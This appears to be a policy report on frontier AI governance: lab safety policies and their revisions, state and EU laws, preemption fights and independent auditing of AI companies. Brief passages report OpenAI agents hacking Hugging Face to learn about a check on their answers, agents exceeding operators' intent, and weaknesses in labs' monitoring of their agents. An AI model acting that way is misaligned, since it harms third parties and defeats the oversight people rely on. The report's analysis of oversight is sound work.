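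When Anthropic first revised the policy, in October 2024, it kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards but loosened other requirements. Evaluations had been due every three months, and Anthropic had finished one set three days late. The revision extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also stopped specifying the tests in advance, and its staff would instead make a case that a model was well short of each threshold. A model that showed a certain ability to act autonomously would no longer automatically trigger higher safety standards, only further tests and faster preparation.

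Anthropic made another change in May 2025, eight days before it first activated its third safety level for a new model. That level includes a standard for protecting the model from theft. The standard had excluded sophisticated insiders only if they worked for a state, and Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. None of these edits was outrageous, and Anthropic published and explained each one. But the trigger was supposed to restrain Anthropic, and the company was adjusting the tests, the timetable and the required safeguards as each became inconvenient.

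On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy containing that threshold.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the company's earlier promise to pause conditional on competitors. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". It still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model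 can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so it would be hard for Anthropic to have clear evidence that it was alone in front. It is also hard to imagine every competitor publishing enough for Anthropic to be sure of that competitor's safeguards. Anthropic can still pause whenever it wants, and in April 2026 it added a sentence saying so. But that decision would depend on its leaders' judgment at the time, which the 2023 promise was supposed to replace.

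### If a rival moves first

By April 2025, OpenAI had made competition a consideration in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the policy's two thresholds, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post criticizing the framework, points out that OpenAI had yet to work out how it would respond to Critical capabilities.

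If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions discourage an override, because a public announcement invites questions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

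The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who measures** | Its own staff; outsiders review some reports | Its own staff; an internal group advises | Its own staff |
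| **Who decides** | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Management | Internal councils |
| **If rivals are less careful** | No promise to delay | May relax its requirements | May not adopt the measures |
| **Who can rewrite the policy** | The board, after consulting a trust | Management, on the internal group's advice | Google |

At all three companies, then, the people whom the trigger would restrain also take the measurements, make the decisions and rewrite the rules. Anthropic has the most outside involvement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to veto the choice of reviewer. However, the founders and employees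 together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's internal advisory group only makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision.

The clauses about rivals also make the companies' safeguards depend on one another. Suppose each of the three has a 10% chance of dropping an important safeguard in a given year, for its own reasons. If they act independently, the chance that all three drop it that year is 0.1%. If any one departure leads the other two to follow, the chance rises to 27%. That is the worst case, and OpenAI's conditions might prevent it. Still, three companies with separate policies offer much less independence than they appear to, because the least careful company can lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

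### Anthropic meets its threshold

The most important of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster progress would bring every other danger sooner. In February 2026, Anthropic set this threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not in its researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had changed the definition again by August.

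Under the current version, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. In the second case, it must be plausible that AI, rather than extra staff or computing, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

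The words "or expects" address the weakness that undermined the bank rules. Benchmark results, like a bank's capital, reflect work done months earlier, so a trigger based on them will act late. In its public offering documents, Anthropic warned on October 26, 2026 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it reported that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR had already found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by July.

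A trigger that uses forecasts acts sooner but is harder to check. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it kept forecasts of future models' performance out of METR's published assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The finding appeared in a document in which it is illegal to mislead investors, so securities law may have contributed more to its disclosure than the safety policy did.

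Anthropic did not halt any activity when it crossed the threshold. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development that other AI systems search for suspicious behavior, more systematic alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review. These measures are useful, and some were already under way. Anthropic does not promise to meet the much stricter industry-wide recommendation for the same threshold, which calls for a strong argument that neither a state-backed team nor the company's own insiders could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe.

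Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

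The 2023 policy had promised this kind of pause, but this one happened because the company's leaders chose it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard before training the next generation. The same leaders can decide in January whether the standard has been met. Still, the pause is evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. Investors even gained from it, at least for a day, as the share price closed almost 16% higher, though they might react differently to a pause that let a rival take the lead.

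Amodei also announced a rule that is closer to a real trigger. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of AI capabilities, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The restriction and its length are fixed, and outsiders could in principle check the dates. But Anthropic decides which models the rule covers, and it calls the rule an experiment. Amodei wants the law to make every leading company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

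Critics have estimated how much time these measures would buy.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to training one model | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; 37 days until superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days until superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | about 2 months until AI fully automates AI research |

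The 37- and 126-day figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the others from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both analyses use forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. Lifland nevertheless welcomes the 14-day wait as practice for a longer one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words.

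### The argument over flexibility

Anthropic defends flexible rules mainly by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while others continue, it loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic conceded in February that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation when it dropped the old promise.

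The company also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules in advance. Fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and the most accurate tests change too often for a board to approve each one. China's four-day experiment supports this argument. A badly chosen threshold can be worse than none, and someone has to be able to correct it.

Critics argue that this much flexibility leaves no commitment at all. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the February rewrite, credits the earlier policy with strengthening safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own policies. But it criticizes Anthropic for changing requirements when they became inconvenient, and for now relying on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. This objection is serious because of the company's interests. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share sale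 documents, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The threshold therefore measures progress toward Anthropic's own commercial goal, and a strict response to crossing it would interrupt the plan investors are relying on.

Lifland accepts that the risks are hard to assess but draws the opposite conclusion. If nobody can reliably judge whether a model is safe enough, a trigger based on that judgment will lead to endless disputes, so a rule should limit something easier to measure. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. As with the stock-market trigger, outsiders could verify the number. But the cap would be cruder, since it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research, and companies could weaken its effect by getting more out of each chip.

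The companies have used the argument about competition to justify too much. A company might reasonably refuse to promise a pause that its rivals need not match, but that is no reason to let it decide whether it has crossed its own threshold or change the definition at short notice. Anthropic could let an outside body decide whether it has crossed the threshold, and wait six months before any looser definition took effect, without giving its rivals much of an advantage. An override could follow the bank rules, which let the regulator depart from the default only if another agency with its own money at stake agrees.

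Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge every leading developer's case for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that includes mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The government could block dangerous training as well as releases, and an agency could lengthen the waiting period. Companies would no longer control the measurements or the power to override. Because the law would bind every American developer, none could cite a less careful domestic rival as a reason to loosen its safeguards. It would not bind Chinese developers, and Congress could still rewrite it under pressure from the companies it restrains.

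## Safety laws in California, New York and the European Union

A legislature can weaken a safety law with one vote. If several jurisdictions regulate the same companies, a developer that wins a weaker law in one of them still has to obey the laws of the others. California, New York and the European Union now have separate laws for the largest AI developers. Since 2025, the US federal government and the EU have both tried to loosen AI rules. These attempts are a first test of whether having separate laws makes the rules harder to weaken.

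### What the three laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone build a biological weapon. The developer must also publish a safety report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

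New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to rewrite much of it to match California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have less time to report incidents than in California.

The EU AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Since August 2025, companies that provide such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this. Most leading Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused.

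| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Who enforces it** | Attorney general | Attorney general, with the new office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
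| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Power to stop a model** | None | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it in the EU |

Only the European Commission can order a model off the market, and the order would apply only in Europe. The developer could still sell the model elsewhere and use it internally. The three laws therefore overlap in giving regulators access to information, but not in the power to stop a model. The EU's fines are also much larger. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

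The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A later rewrite dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. The rewrite made compliance simpler by matching California's law, but it left neither state with a rule against releasing a dangerous model.

Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill in Congress that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm. Its sponsors cited a recent incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face without anyone intending it.

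### Attempts to override the states

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers sought support for similar language that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but again failed to get it through Congress.

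President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

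In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would have stopped states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, the largest developers would have faced federal duties on catastrophic risk, including audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times's *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

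The same two representatives are behind the FRONTIER Act, now the leading bill. It is much narrower and would leave most state laws alone, including those on the use of AI and the protection of children, but it would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the bill could block their successors. In November, Trahan's summary of the bill proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive.

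By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick path to a law.

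### Did one jurisdiction hold when another weakened?

So far, California's duties for the largest models have stayed in force throughout the federal campaign, and the EU's have not changed either. But neither law has yet been needed to catch a danger that the other missed. New York's law lost its strongest provision before it took effect.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. It did so through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Most of the duties that were due to start that August will now start in December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

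SB 53 can't compensate for that delay, because it doesn't cover hiring or lending. The closest American counterpart was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required companies to guard against discrimination in such decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado's governor signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The European Union and Colorado thus weakened similar laws within eleven weeks of each other.

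Nobody coordinated this, and the causes were partly local. Colorado's governor had doubted the law since signing it, and the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But fear of losing ground in AI contributed in both places, and an argument that persuades both legislatures can weaken both laws. The Commission proposed its delay on November 19, 2025, the same day that Quinlan reported the renewed Republican push in Congress.

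### What the laws share

California's SB 53 requires a company to follow a framework that the company wrote itself. New York's law is largely similar, and the EU code calls for a framework with similar content, so a company could use one document for all three with small changes. If the company loosened a threshold in that document, its legal duty would weaken in both states at once. The change would at least be public in California, where the company must publish it with its reasons within 30 days. The EU is better protected because the AI Act itself requires companies to reduce systemic risk, and the AI Office can find a framework inadequate.

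All three laws also use training computation to identify the models of concern. The EU's lower threshold would cover the hidden run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in the verification example, which falls far below the American threshold. A developer that got dangerous abilities out of a much smaller training run could escape all three laws, although the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. The two state laws share a definition of catastrophe that excludes harm building up over many small incidents.

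Most importantly, all three laws rely on the same evidence from developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they have much of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. If a developer's tests miss a danger, all three regulators will receive the same mistaken reassurance. The paper recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. This would reduce the problem, but it would return if all three governments hired the same few testers.

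The pool of experts is small. Of the 18 writers and advisers named in *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge that a new regulator badly needs, but they also mean that the people who write, apply and obey the rules may share assumptions about what a dangerous model looks like.

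### Britain, where no statute applies

A country with no law of its own might hope to benefit from everyone else's. The United Kingdom has a respected AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, but no legislation on frontier AI safety. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps that this leaves. They are:

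1. no definition of acceptable harm
2. no legal right of access to models
3. no independent check on safety claims
4. weak controls on training and on models used internally
5. no required safety evidence before release
6. no mandatory incident reports
7. no power to halt a model
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. poor routes to compensation
10. poor protection for whistleblowers

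Foreign laws fill only some of these gaps. Anyone in London can read the frameworks that companies publish in California. But incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law, and SB 53 provides for sharing them with American officials, not with foreign institutes. The European Commission can recall a model only within the EU.

AISI therefore depends on companies' goodwill. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. So far, companies have voluntarily disclosed some incidents. Narayan (2026), Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents that summer in which AI agents went beyond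 what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported incidents of this kind themselves, but nobody knows how many others went unreported.

The committee's eighth gap would be hard to fill even with a statute. Chinese developers release many models by letting anyone download the weights, which are the numbers that make a model work. A regulator can fine a developer that has a presence in the regulator's country, but can't recall copies from thousands of private computers.

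More laws would not automatically work together either. The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them, so some people who are harmed get no remedy. It also found that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends five interlocking approaches, including an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It asks the government to explain how the five would work together.

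### One rulebook or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares having one international body with having many, and most of its points also apply to states within a country. A single body has more authority, avoids duplicated work, and makes it easier for small countries and groups to take part. When there are many, a company or government can choose the most lenient one. But a central body is slow to create and hard to change, and it may have to weaken its rules to get everyone to join. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be best, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

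A single EU law gives 27 countries a regulator with far more power over developers than California has, but one amendment also postponed the high-risk duties in all 27 at once. Opponents of American state laws, by contrast, have had to fight them state by state, and they have not always won. Tech companies lost in the Senate and in Connecticut in a campaign whose industry side is led by Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

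The industry argues that because AI is sold nationwide, fifty sets of rules would require legal work that large companies can afford and startups can't. State rules may also conflict, and the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the rest. Supporters of preemption add that delays caused by state rules would help China. State officials answer that Congress has had years to write a national standard and hasn't, so preemption would remove state protections without replacing them. Forty attorneys general from both parties made this argument in 2025 against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. States can also try different rules and copy the ones that work.

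The cost argument has some merit against laws like Colorado's original one, which covered many ordinary businesses, but it is weak against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Startups with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from the main duties, and the two laws are so similar that complying with the second adds little work beyond reporting incidents faster. Conflict between states is a more serious worry if they gain the power to stop models, because one state might order a company to shut down a system that another state's hospitals rely on.

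Floor preemption, in which a national law sets a minimum that states can exceed, would provide a national standard and leave states some independence, but state laws would still depend on Congress. Suppose Congress, California and New York each have a 20% chance of gutting their own safety law over a decade. If those decisions were independent, the chance of losing all three laws would be 0.8%. But a Congress that gutted the national law could ban state laws in the same bill. If it did so half the time, the chance of losing all three would be 10.4%. That is still lower than the 20% chance under a national law that forbids stronger state laws.

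With a federal floor, someone must also decide which state laws are more protective than it. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours. If a federal law allowed ten days but covered more kinds of incident, a company could argue that New York's rule was less protective, and might stop sending the 72-hour reports while the courts decided.

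## Who pays, staffs and equips the outside auditors of AI companies

The safety laws in California, New York and the European Union rely mostly on evidence that developers supply, so someone outside the companies has to check it. By late 2026, the White House, several state legislatures and the heads of the leading AI companies had all endorsed outside auditors. They had said much less about who would choose the auditors, pay them and decide what they could see. If the company controls all three, the auditor may fail at the same time as the company's own safety team.

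### What the White House, the states and the companies proposed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a two-page White House accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the monitoring again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

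The audit works as a safeguard only if the board committee responds to the auditor's warnings. If the committee ignores one, the accord gives nobody else the power to act on it.

In December, each company agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to put minimum standards for its controls in place by January 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Companies will therefore hire their auditors before the standards, which they write themselves, are due. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committees, which they "will aim to" convene by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

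The accord also doesn't define "auditor" or "independence". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a firm could help design a company's controls and then judge them, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs an audit firm that might gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that careful auditors need rules that stop careless ones from undercutting them.

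Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Its SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules for access and for publishing the results. California passed SB 813, which requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has so far ordered a study of licensing. These descriptions come from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, whose experts advised on the Illinois and California bills.

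In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to set standards and test advanced models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that examines American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by its members' fees, can fine or expel them, and answers to a federal agency. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September. OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals would have no reason to flatter each other, but they could benefit from exaggerating faults and copying ideas.

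### Auditors' pay: the experiment in Gujarat

The risk to its reputation did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's false accounts, and the firm later collapsed. Enron had paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Supporters of auditing often argue that auditors have a reputation to protect, and the Transparency Coalition gives Andersen's collapse as an example.

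The best evidence on how to fix this comes from industrial pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, picked at random, went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

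- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent technicians to repeat a sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched the repeats.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new one, so the main problem was their incentives rather than their skill.

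Plants with the reformed audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. In another part of the same project, the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some plants, and compliance improved only slightly, so Gujarat got more from changing whom the auditors depended on than from adding inspections.

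The experiment can't fully separate the effects of the four changes, and all of them would be harder to make in AI. Random assignment needs a reasonable number of interchangeable auditors. Checking an auditor's readings requires something that can be measured again, such as a chimney's emissions, and no instrument measures the risk that an AI system will escape control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and companies don't make standardized safety claims that anyone could check. Cotra works at METR, the evaluation group that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. The plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could shut them down, whereas the signatories of the accord answer only to their own boards.

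New York City's 2021 audit law for AI hiring tools left too much to employers, who could largely decide for themselves whether it covered their software. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

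A body like FINRA would pool the money, as in Gujarat, so no company could punish an auditor by taking its fees elsewhere. But the body would still depend on the industry for funding, and if all its members wanted lighter tests, they could apply pressure in one place, through the pooled fees.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment from AI companies, but it still depends on them for access. Three of its investigations in 2026 had quite different terms.

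| | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Agents that hacked Hugging Face | Risk from misaligned models | How much AI speeds up AI research |
| **What METR saw** | About 1,300 transcripts, over six days on OpenAI's premises | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Internal data and about 15 interviews, over eleven weeks |
| **Company's rights** | Redaction | Redaction and veto | Redaction |
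| **What the company cut** | Nothing important to the conclusions | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The OpenAI investigation shows that auditors can learn more from a few days inside a company. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR's team concluded the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find out about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. An outsider could hardly have learned that without the transcripts.

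For the October review, METR had only Anthropic's own account to work from. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed all of this but did not change any of the conclusions, which is evidence that METR doesn't only tell companies what they want to hear.

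METR had much better access for the November assessment. Between mid-August and late October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

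Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The difference mattered because a doubling in the pace of progress was part of Anthropic's threshold. Five days after METR published, the company said it had met that threshold.

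Readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. The published evidence also leaves much room for disagreement. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

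Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible, since a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous to publish as well as commercially valuable. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it did so. A government body with legal access could also have shown the evidence to a second team under secrecy rules.

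In these three cases, the company cut the most from the investigation that had the deepest access. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the trade-off makes sense, because deeper access exposes more information that a company may want to keep confidential. The company can also withhold access, which makes evaluators depend on its goodwill. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with the companies shaped its process and how hard it resisted redactions. An accountant who fears losing a fee is in a similar position. The FRONTIER Act would weaken this dependence by legally requiring companies to give outside evaluators access, at least if the companies could not freely choose or dismiss them.

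### Where the staff come from and go

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges is openly hostile, but starts from METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR had to follow the rules for financial auditors, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated, it would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic.

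People do move between AI companies, the organizations that evaluate or study them, funders and government. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, also came from OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. That institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, then joined Anthropic. Cotra came to METR from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, now called Coefficient Giving. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. In 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, to found a startup that aims to automate work.

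Some people also work for two organizations at once. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the OpenAI investigation under contract to METR, is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety group. The two groups also work together. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A plan that counted METR and Redwood as two separate safeguards would be relying partly on the same people's judgment for both.

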